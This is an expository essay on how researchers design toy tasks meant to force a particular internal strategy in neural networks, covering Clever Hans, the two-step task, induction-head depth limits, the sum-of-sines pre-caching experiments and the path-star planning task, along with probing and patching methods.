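# Designing Toy Tasks That Require a Particular Internal Strategy

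## What it means for a task to require a strategy

In neural network research, a toy task is a small artificial problem whose rules, data and correct answers the experimenter knows completely. Researchers use toy tasks to find out whether a network looks ahead to a later step before choosing an earlier one, searches through possible routes, keeps track of a situation as events change it, or represents a goal. They design a problem that they argue only one such strategy can solve. Then they train a network on it and examine the network's internal activity for signs of the strategy.

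The argument matters because we can learn little about a network's method from its score. A network learns its procedure through training rather than having it written by a programmer. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its outputs match the correct ones, and it can produce any procedure that lowers the error. Two networks with identical scores may therefore work quite differently, and one of them may rely on a shortcut, a way of getting the right answers without the strategy the designer intended.

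The reasoning from score to strategy has three lines:

1. Any system of kind A and size B that scores at least p on task T uses strategy S.
2. This network is a system of kind A and size B, and it scores at least p on T.
3. So this network uses S.

Line 2 is a matter of measurement. Nearly all the difficulty is in line 1, the necessity claim. It is false if some other algorithm gives the same answers. It can also be true of small systems but false of the network under study, if that network has more memory than the designer assumed. With enough memory, a network can solve any finite task by storing a table of answers. The claim can also be true but uninformative, when S is described so loosely that every successful system fits the description. Suppose "looking ahead" means only that activity at one word carries some information about later words. By that definition, most language models look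 ahead. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) points out that this may be only because the features that help with the present word happen to help with later ones too.

"Any system" is also ambiguous. Strictly, it covers every possible setting of the weights, including settings that no training run would reach. Often the designer has evidence only that training tends not to produce an alternative strategy. That may be enough for the experiment at hand, but this tendency may not hold under a different training procedure.

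### Clever Hans and the two-step task

Psychologists faced this problem in the early 1900s, when a horse named Hans seemed to do arithmetic, read and tell the date by tapping a hoof. A commission looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported that Hans tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of tests when the questioner knew the number, and in 8% when the questioner did not. With large blinders on, Hans was right 89% of the time when the questioner stood in view and 6% when the questioner was out of view. He wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort could not explain the difference.

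The cue was posture. Questioners bent forward slightly after posing a problem, which started the tapping, and jerked their heads up very slightly at the right number, which stopped it. Pfungst then produced the cue on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent until 20, and Hans tapped 20. When he asked for 3 plus 4 and moved at 14, Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six tests of this sort gave the same result. These tests are the convincing evidence because Hans gave wrong answers that the posture explanation predicted and the arithmetic explanation did not.

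Machine learning researchers now use the horse's name too. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a 2024 survey, treats "Clever Hans behaviour" as another term for shortcut use. It defines a spurious correlation as one between the answer and input features that aren't relevant to solving the task in the intended way, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decision on such a correlation. Spurious correlations can come from the world (waterbirds do tend to appear in front of water), from the way someone collected the data, or from a training method that shows the model part of the answer.

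The two-step task is a harder case than Hans, whose sums nobody had designed to exclude cue-reading. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) built the task to separate planning from habit, and in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* they had 17 people work through about 200 trials each. People first chose between two symbols. One symbol led to a particular second stage 70% of the time and to another 30% of the time; the other symbol had the opposite odds. At whichever second stage they reached, people chose between two options whose chances of paying money drifted slowly.

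The design relies on habit and planning leading to different choices after an unusual transition. Say someone picks the left symbol, lands at the stage that usually follows the right symbol, and wins. A person acting from habit, repeating whatever ended in reward, would tend to pick the left symbol again. A planner who knows the odds would switch to the right symbol, because it is more likely to lead back to the stage where they just won. Daw and colleagues found both tendencies. In the best-fitting model, the median person's choices were weighted 61% towards habit and 39% towards planning.

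All the evidence lies in this pattern of choices, because simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* show that planning does not improve accuracy in the two-step task. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) shows by simulation that an agent can switch choices after a rewarded rare transition without planning, which contradicts the task's underlying claim that such a switch requires planning. One simulated agent followed fixed rules such as "after a reward at stage *a*, choose A". Another estimated which stage was currently richer, based on where recent rewards had appeared, and had a fixed response to each estimate. Neither computed where an action would lead, yet both switched after rare transitions as a planner does. The second agent was very hard to tell from a planner.

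Improving the task also made planning easier to imitate. In the original version, a simulated planner won on 55.7% of trials and a simple habit learner on 55.8%. Akam and colleagues simplified the task and made its odds more extreme, which raised the planner to 64.9% and the habit learner to 59.4%. But with these odds, where the last reward came from was also a better guide to the next choice, and the agent that estimated which stage was richer now did about as well as the planner. They doubt that this explains most of the human results, since people in those studies knew the structure of the task and did only about 200 trials, too few to pick up the regularity. The explanation is more plausible for heavily trained animals.

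One remedy is to change the task. The experiment in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* occasionally swapped the common and rare transitions, which breaks the link between where a reward appeared and which first choice is right. The alternative is to record brain activity. In *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024) trained 18 mice on a two-step task. They could not tell planning from inference about the richer stage using about 181,000 trials of behaviour, but they could using recordings of dopamine activity. A reward at one stage lowered the dopamine response to the other stage on the next trial, which fits an animal that treats the two stages as linked but not the standard planning model.

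### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

Many of the networks in this field are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in a toy task, symbols such as the numbers that label a graph's nodes. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, in which every position collects information from other positions, weighted by how well their contents match a learned query. In language models, a position collects only from itself and earlier positions. A feedforward step then transforms the result at each position separately. Both steps add their output to the position's vector, so the vector accumulates results from layer to layer. Researchers call this accumulating vector the residual stream, and call the values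 inside the network its activations.

After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, then converts these scores into probabilities. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. To produce a longer answer, the model appends a token to the input and runs again.

The number of layers in a transformer limits how many sequential steps it can perform in a single pass, however hard the problem is. Later positions can use attention to read results computed at earlier positions. Most arguments about what a transformer must do on a toy task start from one of these two facts.

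### Four grounds for a necessity claim

Designers defend line 1 on grounds of information, depth, capacity or the exclusion of known shortcuts, often on several at once.

A network that reads a series of cup swaps one at a time, and can't look back at earlier ones, must carry forward something equivalent to the ball's position. Otherwise, two situations with different correct answers would leave it in the same internal state, and it would get one of them wrong. This argument establishes what information the network must store, but not the format. The argument is much weaker for a transformer, whose final token can attend to every swap at once, so it could compute the answer there without tracking the ball along the way.

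**Depth.** In the induction task, a network must find the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and output the token that followed it. For example, after "A B … A", the answer is B. A small two-layer transformer can do this. The first layer copies each token's identity to the next position, and the second finds the position whose copied token matches the current one. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that a one-layer transformer cannot do the task unless it is enormous.

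Their proof uses a game in which Alice holds a string of k bits, Bob holds a position in the string, and Bob must name the bit at that position after one message from Alice. Alice does not know which bit Bob needs, so her message has to be at least k bits long. The two then write a token sequence together. Alice's bits fill every second place, and Bob puts a question mark just before the bit he wants and zeros before the others. The sequence ends with another question mark, where the correct output is the bit Bob wants.

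In a one-layer transformer, the last position receives only a weighted average and a total weight from Alice's tokens for each attention head (heads are attention steps that run in parallel). Alice can compute these alone and send them in a message whose length is proportional to h × m × p, where h is the number of heads, m is the length of the vectors and p is the number of bits of precision. A one-layer network that solved the induction task would let the players win the game, so h × m × p must grow at least in proportion to the sequence length, n. A two-layer network can solve the task with constant h and m, and with p growing only as the logarithm of n. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) lists a similar one-layer limit for recognising Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets.

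Even this theorem, which is about as firm as a necessity claim gets, rules out only one-layer solutions below a certain size. It does not establish that a given two-layer network solves the task by copying and matching, which would require a further argument or an examination of the network's internals.

A designer can argue that a task requires a strategy because the network lacks the capacity for the alternative. Wu and colleagues built a task in which the answer sometimes requires the sum of ten sine values, one for each of the ten preceding inputs. A network can compute each sine as its input arrives, or compute all ten at the last moment within one layer. They expected the second approach to do much worse with the same number of parameters. They write that the task "can only be completed via explicit pre-caching", that is, by computing values before they are needed. This claim rests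 on a judgement about what one layer can compute, so a sufficiently wide network could complete the task without pre-caching.

**Exclusion of known shortcuts.** In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) gave a network the connections of a tree and asked for the path to a goal. They shuffled the list of connections so that its order would not reveal the path. Excluding known shortcuts is the most common ground for saying that a task requires a strategy. I think it is also the weakest, because a designer can exclude only the shortcuts that come to mind, which is why the two-step task failed.

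Each of the four holds only relative to an architecture, a budget and a data distribution, and changing any of these can undo it. If a model may write out intermediate steps before answering, each token it writes gives it another forward pass, so an argument about the depth of a single pass no longer applies. If the sequences are short, a one-layer network can be big enough for the induction task. If the trees' connections are listed in order, the model may be able to copy the path from the input. Wu and colleagues likewise note that whether a model needs to compute ahead depends on the architecture and the data together.

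### Probes and causal interventions

A claim that a task requires a strategy can be wrong in many ways, so researchers also check the network directly. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to predict some quantity, such as the goal of a maze, from the network's activations. If a linear probe succeeds on examples it wasn't trained on, the activations contain the quantity in an accessible form.

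A network's activations may contain a quantity that the network doesn't use. When von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number to the horse Hans and asked for the sum, neither man knowing the other's number, Hans was right in only 3 of 31 tests. He had heard both numbers, and a probe on his auditory nerve could presumably have decoded them. Similarly, a network's activations can contain information that was already in the input, or that training put there for another purpose, without any later layer using it. A powerful probe may also compute the quantity itself from other information in the activations. Researchers guard against this by keeping the probe simple and by testing it on activations from before the supposed computation, where it should fail.

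To learn whether the network uses the information a probe reads, researchers have to change the activations and watch the output. Ablation deletes a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero. This shows whether the component matters, though any damage to the network may hurt performance. Pfungst dealt with a similar worry by testing Hans in blinders both when the horse could see the questioner and when he couldn't. Activation patching is more specific. The researcher runs the network on two inputs with different correct answers, copies chosen activations from one run into the other, and measures how far the logits shift from one answer towards the other.

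Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about what a component represents. If a component carries only the parent of the goal node, then its activations should be interchangeable between any two trees that share that parent. The researcher swaps them and computes the share of performance that survives:

(L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

Here L is the loss, a measure of error. The three losses are those of the model after the swap, a model that guesses uniformly, and the intact model. A score near 1 means the swap did no harm, as the hypothesis predicts, and a score near 0 means it reduced the network to guessing. Brinkmann and colleagues regard this as stronger evidence about a component's role than patching gives.

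Interventions have a problem similar to loose description. To test whether a network implements an algorithm, a researcher needs a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if this mapping can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm. They also found mappings that passed the intervention test 100% of the time for language models with random weights, which could not do the task at all. Allowing only linear mappings avoids this problem, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that some information is stored in other ways.

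The problem also arises without exotic mappings. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments on networks small enough that every candidate explanation could be listed. Even for simple logical functions, several circuits reproduced the same behaviour and several algorithms passed the causal tests. Sun and Toneva (2026) observe in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that the field still lacks a precise notion of a valid interpretation.

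Networks whose strategy is known in advance are useful mainly because researchers can check detection methods against them. One can build such a network by hand. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes a network built to carry out a chosen algorithm for comparing pairs of objects, then turns to a network trained on the same task, whose weights give no insight into whether it implements that algorithm. The strategy of a hand-built network is certain, but the network may look nothing like a trained one. If the claim that a toy task requires a strategy is sound, researchers have a reason to expect that strategy in a network trained on the task, and the reason doesn't depend on the method being tested. They can then check whether a supposed detector of search finds it in a network that has to search, and finds none in a network with random weights. If the claim is wrong, though, a good detector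 looks broken when it finds no search, and a bad one that reports search in every trained network looks fine.

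## Computing ahead: the sum-of-sines task

A language model's activations at one word often carry information about words several places later. Wu and colleagues built the sum-of-sines task to investigate two possible explanations. In pre-caching, training leads the network to compute something at one position that is useful only at later positions. In breadcrumbs, the network computes at each position only what helps with the output there, and some of those results also happen to be useful later.

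The post *How LLMs Are and Are Not Myopic* (2023) uses the Eiffel Tower as an example of computation for the future. Language models retrieve facts about the tower, such as its location, as soon as they read its name, even though the next word will almost certainly be "is". This could also be breadcrumbs, if knowing the location slightly improves the guess at the next word.

A probe can't distinguish the two explanations, because it would find the location in either case. The explanations differ over whether the network learned to compute the location from errors at that word or from errors at later words. Wu and colleagues therefore needed a quantity that is useless when it first becomes available but useful soon after, and a way to train a network without any signal from later errors.

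### The task

Each example is a sequence of 64 positions. At position n the network receives x_n, a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and z_n, a coin flip that comes up 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It must output

y_n = z_n × [sin(10x_(n−1)) + sin(10x_(n−2)) + … + sin(10x_(n−10))] + (1 − z_n) × x_n

When the coin shows 0, the network only has to copy its current input. When it shows 1, the network has to add up the sines of the previous ten inputs, excluding the current one.

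A version with three sines instead of ten is short enough to do by hand. Suppose the first four inputs are 0.1, 0.5, 0.8 and −0.3. If the coin at position 4 shows 0, the answer is −0.3. If it shows 1, the answer is

sin(1) + sin(5) + sin(8) ≈ 0.84 − 0.96 + 0.99 = 0.87

At position 5 the window moves along by one. If the coin shows 1 there, the answer is

sin(5) + sin(8) + sin(−3) ≈ −0.96 + 0.99 − 0.14 = −0.11

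Computing sin(−3) at position 4 gains the network nothing at position 4, whichever way the coin falls, but position 5 may need it.

The coin determines how often this preparation is useful. In the full task, the chance that none of the next ten positions needs a given sine is (1 − p)^10, which is about 3% at p = 0.3, 35% at p = 0.1 and 90% at p = 0.01.

### Two ways to get the sum

Wu and colleagues wrote out two algorithms for a two-layer transformer.

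| Step | Pre-caching | Brute force |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | Compute sin(10x_n) and store it | Compute nothing |
| Layer 2, attention | Read the ten stored sines | Read the ten raw inputs |
| Layer 2, feedforward | Add the sines; output the sum or x_n, depending on z_n | Compute ten sines and add them; output the sum or x_n, depending on z_n |

Both algorithms give the right answers, so the task does not strictly require pre-caching. Wu and colleagues expect brute force to do badly because one layer would have to compute a function of ten inputs at once. They cite a general result that the guaranteed accuracy of a fixed-size network worsens exponentially as the number of inputs grows.

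That result covers arbitrary functions, and a sum of ten sines is an easy one to approximate because a layer can treat each input separately. If k neurons approximate one sine well enough, 10k neurons approximate all ten. The trained networks had 512 neurons in each feedforward step. Brute force would have about 51 of them for each sine, while pre-caching can use nearly all 512 for one.

Reading the inputs is a second obstacle. Each attention head returns only one weighted average, and these networks had two heads per layer, so ten raw inputs would arrive mixed together unless an earlier step had sorted them into separate coordinates. A network with ten heads, one for each of the ten places back, and ten times as many neurons could do the task in a single layer without pre-caching. The claim that the task requires pre-caching is therefore limited to small networks. A two-layer transformer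 with two heads per layer and vectors of length 128 is unlikely to do well unless it computes the sines early.

### Training without later losses

Training adjusts weights by following gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would change the loss. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, but we can split the gradient into parts by treating each position as if it had its own copy. With three positions, there are six parts. Three measure how a position's copy affects the loss at that same position. The other three measure how position 1's copy affects the losses at positions 2 and 3, and how position 2's copy affects the loss at position 3. Only these cross-position parts can train a network to pre-cache.

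In myopic training, later positions still read earlier ones through attention, but they read a copy of the earlier activations that passes no gradient back. An error at position 5 can therefore change how position 5 uses what it reads, but not what position 4 computes for it.

To define the resulting measures, write ℓ_i(φ, θ) for the average loss at position i when all earlier positions run with weights φ and position i itself runs with weights θ. Ordinary training looks for the θ that minimises Σ ℓ_i(θ, θ), the sum over all positions. Weights φ are myopic if no other weights would do better on the present answers, given a past computed with φ:

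Σ ℓ_i(φ, φ) = min over θ of Σ ℓ_i(φ, θ)

The myopia gap is the extra loss that the best myopic weights incur compared with the best weights of any kind:

myopia gap = min over myopic φ of Σ ℓ_i(φ, φ) − min over θ of Σ ℓ_i(θ, θ)

For one particular trained network, with weights φ, Wu and colleagues define the local myopia bonus:

local myopia bonus = Σ ℓ_i(φ, φ) − min over θ of Σ ℓ_i(φ, θ)

To estimate the bonus, they freeze the trained network and train a second network only to get the present answer right, using the frozen network's activations for everything in the past. If the original network gives up accuracy on the present answer to prepare for later ones, the second network should be clearly more accurate.

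Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training leads to myopic weights, but the proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss with a single minimum, which transformers don't have. So the measured gap is a difference between two training runs, and it includes the effect of any trouble the myopic network has in learning.

### What the networks learned

For each of four values of p, Wu and colleagues trained one network normally and one myopically, on 30 million sequences each. The sum appears in only a fraction p of positions, so the table shows each loss divided by p to make the columns comparable.

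| Training | p = 1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0074 | 0.0030 | 0.016 | 0.096 |
| Myopic | 1.26 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 1.10 |

A network that always answers zero scores 1.26 when p = 1. At lower values of p, 1.26 is the score of a network that copies x_n correctly when the coin shows 0 and answers zero when it shows 1.

At p = 0.3, the myopic network's loss was only 18% lower than the loss from ignoring the sines, while the ordinary network's loss was more than 300 times smaller than the myopic network's. At p = 1, the myopic network learned nothing useful. The ordinary network did well even at p = 0.01, where about nine in ten of the sines it could store would go unused.

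The probes fit the pre-caching algorithm layer by layer. Wu and colleagues fitted linear regressions to the network's activations to predict the current sine and each of the earlier ones:

- Before layer 1, the activations at position n correlated only with the raw input x_n.
- After layer 1, they correlated with sin(10x_n) but with none of the earlier sines.
- After layer 2, they correlated with sin(10x_n) and with all ten earlier sines.

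The ten earlier sines all lay along a single direction in the final activations, as expected if the network stores only their sum. The current sine lay along a different direction, apparently left over from layer 1.

A linear probe can't produce the sine on its own. sin(10x) completes a full cycle every 0.63 units of x, so it has almost no linear relationship with x. For normally distributed x, the correlation between the two is below 10^−20. The network's initial embedding is a linear function of its inputs, so a linear probe can't recover the sine from it. If a probe can recover the sine after layer 1, layer 1 must have computed it.

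The myopic network is a negative control. It had the same architecture, data and number of training steps as the ordinary network, and lacked only the signal from later losses. If it had solved the task, that would have shown that a network this size could learn the brute-force algorithm, and the ordinary network's success would have been poor evidence of pre-caching. The myopic network's activations suggested at most a crude version of brute force. More training would probably not have helped. *Distillation of Do Language Models Plan for Future Tokens* (2024) quotes a reply from one of the researchers saying that the myopic network's loss stayed at its initial level for the entire run, which matches the result at p = 1, while the ordinary network's loss was near zero for most of it.

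This evidence is weaker than a proof. The control shows only that one training procedure failed to find a brute-force solution, and one might exist that training doesn't reach. The probes show only that the sine is present after layer 1, and Wu and colleagues did not report deleting or swapping the stored sines to see whether later sums changed accordingly. Even so, the ordinary network computes the sums accurately, and the stored sines are by far the most plausible source.

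They also compared the two kinds of training on multiplication, where nobody had specified which intermediate results a network would need. Both networks were almost perfect when either number had at most three digits. On four-digit times eight-digit problems, the ordinary network got 99% right and the myopic one 26%. Padding the numbers with extra zeros helped the ordinary network, apparently because it used those positions for computation. The same padding cut the myopic network's accuracy on five-digit pairs from 39% to 5%. Myopic training doesn't reward a network for doing arithmetic at a zero when the next token is just another zero, and the longer input may make the relevant digits harder to find.

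### The same measure on ordinary text

In the same 2024 paper, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. The loss is cross-entropy, and the last column converts it into the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty.

| Model | Loss | Equivalent choices |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 | 27 |
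| Myopic | 3.40 | 30 |
| Second network reading the ordinary model's past | 3.26 | 26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 | 206 |

The myopia gap is 0.12 and the local myopia bonus is 0.02. The ordinary model gets a benefit of 2.05 from access to the past, and the myopic model keeps 94% of that benefit even though its earlier positions were never trained to help later ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what GPT-2 does. The myopic model was slightly better than the ordinary one at the start of a passage, where it could use all its capacity to predict the next token, but became worse than the ordinary one as the past grew longer.

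They then tested Pythia, a family of language models, at sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The gap grew with size from 70 million parameters upwards. This result is harder to interpret than GPT-2's because they started from Pythia's published weights, which ordinary training had already shaped, and continued training on 10 million short sequences. Pre-cached features could have survived the myopic phase, making the gap too small, or the change of method could have disrupted larger models more, making it too big.

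*How LLMs Are and Are Not Myopic* describes an informal experiment that suggests the same conclusion. It compared four ordinary transformers with four myopic ones, ranging from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Myopia reduced performance minimally at the smallest size and more as size increased. The post gives no figures and cautions against treating the experiment as strong evidence.

A small gap shows that a network can predict nearly as well without learning to prepare for later tokens, but an ordinarily trained network may still prepare for them. The gap is a net figure, because a myopic network predicts the present token better by not preparing for the future, but predicts later tokens worse. Both effects could be large and nearly cancel. The local myopia bonus of 0.02 is evidence against this for GPT-2, since it suggests that the model gives up very little accuracy on the present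 token. But the bonus would also be small if a network had enough spare capacity to pre-cache a good deal while losing almost no accuracy on the present token.

Averaging can also hide preparation that matters for only a few tokens. If one token in a hundred depended on earlier preparation, and a myopic model lost 3 units of cross-entropy on each of those, the average gap would be only 0.03. A language model could therefore choose a rhyme in advance, as some larger ones seem to, with little effect on this measure. Passages of 64 tokens also leave little room for preparation to improve later predictions, and the gap in GPT-2 was still present late in the passage.

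### Later uses of myopic training

The main later use is in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* by Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), who study which training signals produce a given feature. Besides the loss at the current position and the losses at later ones, they identify a third source, circuit sharing. Because all positions use the same weights, a feature that is useful at one position can appear at others where it isn't. Circuit sharing couldn't help the myopic network on the sum of sines, because no position needs the sine of its own input. In text, the same feature may help at one word but not at the next, so finding a feature that is useless at its own position doesn't establish pre-caching.

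One of their toy tasks resembles the induction task. The network reads ten random tokens and must output whichever token most often followed "A". A two-layer network can solve it by recording at each position whether the preceding token was "A", then counting the positions with that mark. The record doesn't help predict the next token while the tokens are random. Standard networks reached 99% accuracy and myopic ones 76%. In ordinary text, the previous word usually helps to predict the next one, so training can lead even a myopic network to record it. This may be part of why GPT-2's gap was small. Rofin and colleagues also suspect that their standard network learned a less robust solution, possibly a shortcut, instead of the two-layer circuit they had designed the task around.

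On simple children's stories, a four-layer network had a loss of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. That gap of 0.76 is more than six times GPT-2's, though the network is much smaller. The data and the amount of training differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they are evidence against a simple rule that small networks hardly pre-cache. Parts of speech and grammatical relations could be read from the myopic network's activations about as well as from the ordinary network's. Later losses mattered most for a feature that tracked how far into the original story a passage appeared.

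Rofin and colleagues also examined the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, a language model from Google. They deleted features one at a time and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on later ones. Separately, they trained a linear map to predict tokens further ahead from the model's activations. Features whose effects were mostly delayed contributed less to these predictions than features with immediate effects. They call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs, but it applies only to lookahead that a linear map can read. An intermediate result prepared for later use need not reveal any later output. In the sum-of-sines task, one stored sine explains only about a tenth of the variation in the next sum, yet the ordinary network appears to depend on it.

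*The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) redesigns the transformer so that prediction and preparation no longer share the same activations. It inserts an extra position after each token to predict the next token, while the original position mainly stores information for later. This lowered the loss at every model size tested, by 0.042 at 53 million parameters and 0.068 at 1.7 billion. Extra computation accounts for part of the gain, but a control with the same extra step and no separation still had a loss about 0.02 higher than the separated model. Prediction and preparation therefore do seem to compete mildly in an ordinary transformer.

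*Which State Should Prediction Read?* (Kim, 2026) also gives the two jobs separate weights, and reports losses 0.042 to 0.079 lower than those of a standard transformer with equal computation and equal non-embedding parameters. Attention heads on the storage side recorded each position's previous token, and heads on the prediction side matched against that record. Deleting the storage heads hurt the retrieval of earlier material more than it hurt other predictions, which is causal evidence that later positions in this model use what earlier ones store.

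*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) estimates how much information about each token of an answer is present in the model's activity before it starts answering. That information stayed high for tokens well into the answer in models trained on a path-finding task, but declined steadily with distance in models trained on strings from an artificial grammar. Unlike myopic training, this measure can't distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs, because it detects information regardless of its origin.

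## Looking ahead: the path-star graph

In the sum-of-sines task, a network learned from errors at later positions to prepare for those positions. The path-star task also seems to require preparation, and a simple method solves it, but ordinary training fails to teach that method. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed the task in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* to examine a common suspicion that models trained to predict one token at a time plan poorly.

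A path-star graph has a start node with several arms of equal length leading out of it, none of which branch. The network receives a shuffled list of the graph's edges, followed by the start node and a goal node at the end of one arm. It must write the path from start to goal. Each example uses new random node labels, so a label has no meaning beyond its own example.

Suppose the start is 7, the arms are 7-3-9 and 7-5-2, and the goal is 9. The prompt might be

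5 2 | 7 3 | 3 9 | 7 5 / 7 9 =

where each edge begins with the node nearer the start. The correct answer is 7 3 9. The first 7 is trivial, because the prompt contains it. Next the network must choose between 3 and 5, and the edges that leave 7 give no reason to prefer either. After 3, only one edge leads onward, so the network just has to copy its far end.

One way to make the choice is to follow every arm outwards and see which reaches 9, but it is simpler to work backwards from 9. Only one edge ends at 9, and it begins at 3, which is next to the start. Every node except the start has exactly one node before it, so tracing back never involves a choice.

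The necessity claim here is about which information the network must use. With the same edges but a goal of 2, the right first step would be 5. A network that ignores the goal, or the edges connecting the goal to the start, can only guess, and with d arms it will be right 1/d of the time. The network must therefore use the end of the path to choose the beginning, but it doesn't have to trace the arm one edge at a time. A transformer could link every node to the one two steps back, then four, then eight, and cover a 20-node arm in five rounds.

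### How teacher forcing creates a shortcut

In training, a language model usually reads the correct earlier tokens of an answer instead of its own output, a practice called teacher forcing. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that teacher forcing can prevent a model from learning to predict the next token well. A familiar criticism of next-token prediction assumes that training has succeeded at this, and concerns mistakes made when the model is used: if each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer contains a mistake about 87% of the time.

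When the network learns to predict the 9 in 7 3 9, its input already contains the correct 3. It can find the edge that begins with 3 and copy the other end without using the goal. This is much the same lookup as in the induction task, which small transformers learn easily. On longer arms, the same lookup gives every node after the first step. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, because the network relies on part of the answer that its trainer has shown it.

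The Clever Hans cheat fails even on new examples of the same kind as the training data, whereas many shortcuts fail only when the test data differ. It fails because the model isn't given the correct first step at test time. More training data wouldn't remove the cheat, since the lookup fits the later nodes of any number of examples.

Once the network has learned the lookup, its loss on the later nodes and the gradients from them are close to zero, leaving only the loss on the first step. On a five-node arm, finding that step by tracing back takes three lookups in a row, and one wrong lookup leads to an unrelated node. A network that gets two of the three lookups right predicts the first step no better than one that gets none right, so learning part of the procedure does little to reduce the loss.

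Bachmann and Nagarajan generalise this in a proposition. Suppose a task requires composing l subroutines from a set C of candidates with discrete outputs. Suppose also that changing any one subroutine completely changes each of the first k tokens of the answer. Then learning the task from those k tokens alone takes time at least proportional to |C|^l. With ten candidates and five steps, there are 100,000 combinations, and only one lowers the loss.

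The proposition depends on three assumptions:

- **No helpful bias.** The network hasn't already learned the steps elsewhere, and training doesn't favour using the same subroutine at every step. If it did, ten candidates would leave only ten possibilities to try, because tracing back repeats a single lookup.
- **Too many graphs to memorise.** If the training set covers nearly every arrangement of edges, the network can store answers instead of computing them.
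- **Long arms.** With three-node arms, as in the example above, the first step is simply the node before the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan expect a network to learn this easily.

They present the argument as conceptual and give no formal proof. The first assumption is doubtful for this task because all the steps are alike, and they acknowledge that the argument might not apply to parallel methods such as doubling. The evidence that the first step is hard to learn therefore comes mostly from their experiments.

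### What the networks learned

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two 12-layer networks from scratch: a GPT-style transformer and Mamba, a recurrent network that carries a running summary forward instead of attending to earlier tokens. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a 36-layer transformer that had already been trained on ordinary text. They gave each network 200,000 training examples with labels drawn from 100 numbers, then tested it on new graphs with the same number and length of arms.

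All three fitted the training examples but did no better than guessing on new ones. With five-node arms, they produced the correct path in 49% to 50% of tests with two arms, 19% to 20% with five, and 8% to 10% with ten. The networks trained from scratch made up to 500 passes through the data, so it is unlikely that they just needed more training.

To expose the cheat, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the networks a random neighbour of the start as the first step, whether or not it led to the goal. On graphs with up to ten arms, the networks followed that neighbour's arm to its end in 96% to 100% of tests. A network that could plan might do the same after a forced mistake, because following the next edge was the right rule in every training example. The test therefore shows how the networks produced the later nodes. Their chance-level accuracy on the first step is the evidence that they didn't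 plan.

Accumulating errors can't explain the failure. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied the correct first step, the small transformer completed the path almost perfectly, even on arms of length 40.

They then changed the training. The table gives GPT-2 Large's accuracy on new graphs, in per cent.

| Training | 2 arms of 5 nodes | 2 arms of 20 | 5 arms of 5 | 10 arms of 5 | 20 arms of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
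| Guessing an arm | 50 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Ordinary | 48.9 | 49.2 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| First step only | 50.2 | 50.4 | 18.9 | 10.4 | 4.5 |
| Reversed path | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Teacherless | 99.9 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 |

When the network was trained on the first step alone, accuracy stayed at chance. If the cheat did harm by drawing the network towards a bad solution, removing the later nodes should have helped. The result instead supports the view that the network needs the later nodes as guidance and loses that guidance when it learns to look them up.

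In reversed training, the network writes the path from goal to start, so each next node is the only one that precedes the node just written. Even the small networks solved this version, except with 20 arms. Bachmann and Nagarajan take this as evidence that the architectures can learn the right-to-left solution. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the reversed network needs only one lookup in each forward pass, whereas the original task requires all the lookups in a single pass before the network writes the first step.

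Teacherless training prevents this lookup by replacing every answer token in the input with the same dummy token, in both training and testing. The network is still trained to output the correct path, so it has to derive the whole path from the prompt. GPT-2 Large did this on four of the six kinds of graph tested, including one with two arms of ten nodes. On graphs with five arms, it learned the nodes nearest the goal first and the first step last. One would expect this order if the network traces the path back from the goal, since finding the node before the goal takes one lookup and each earlier node takes one more.

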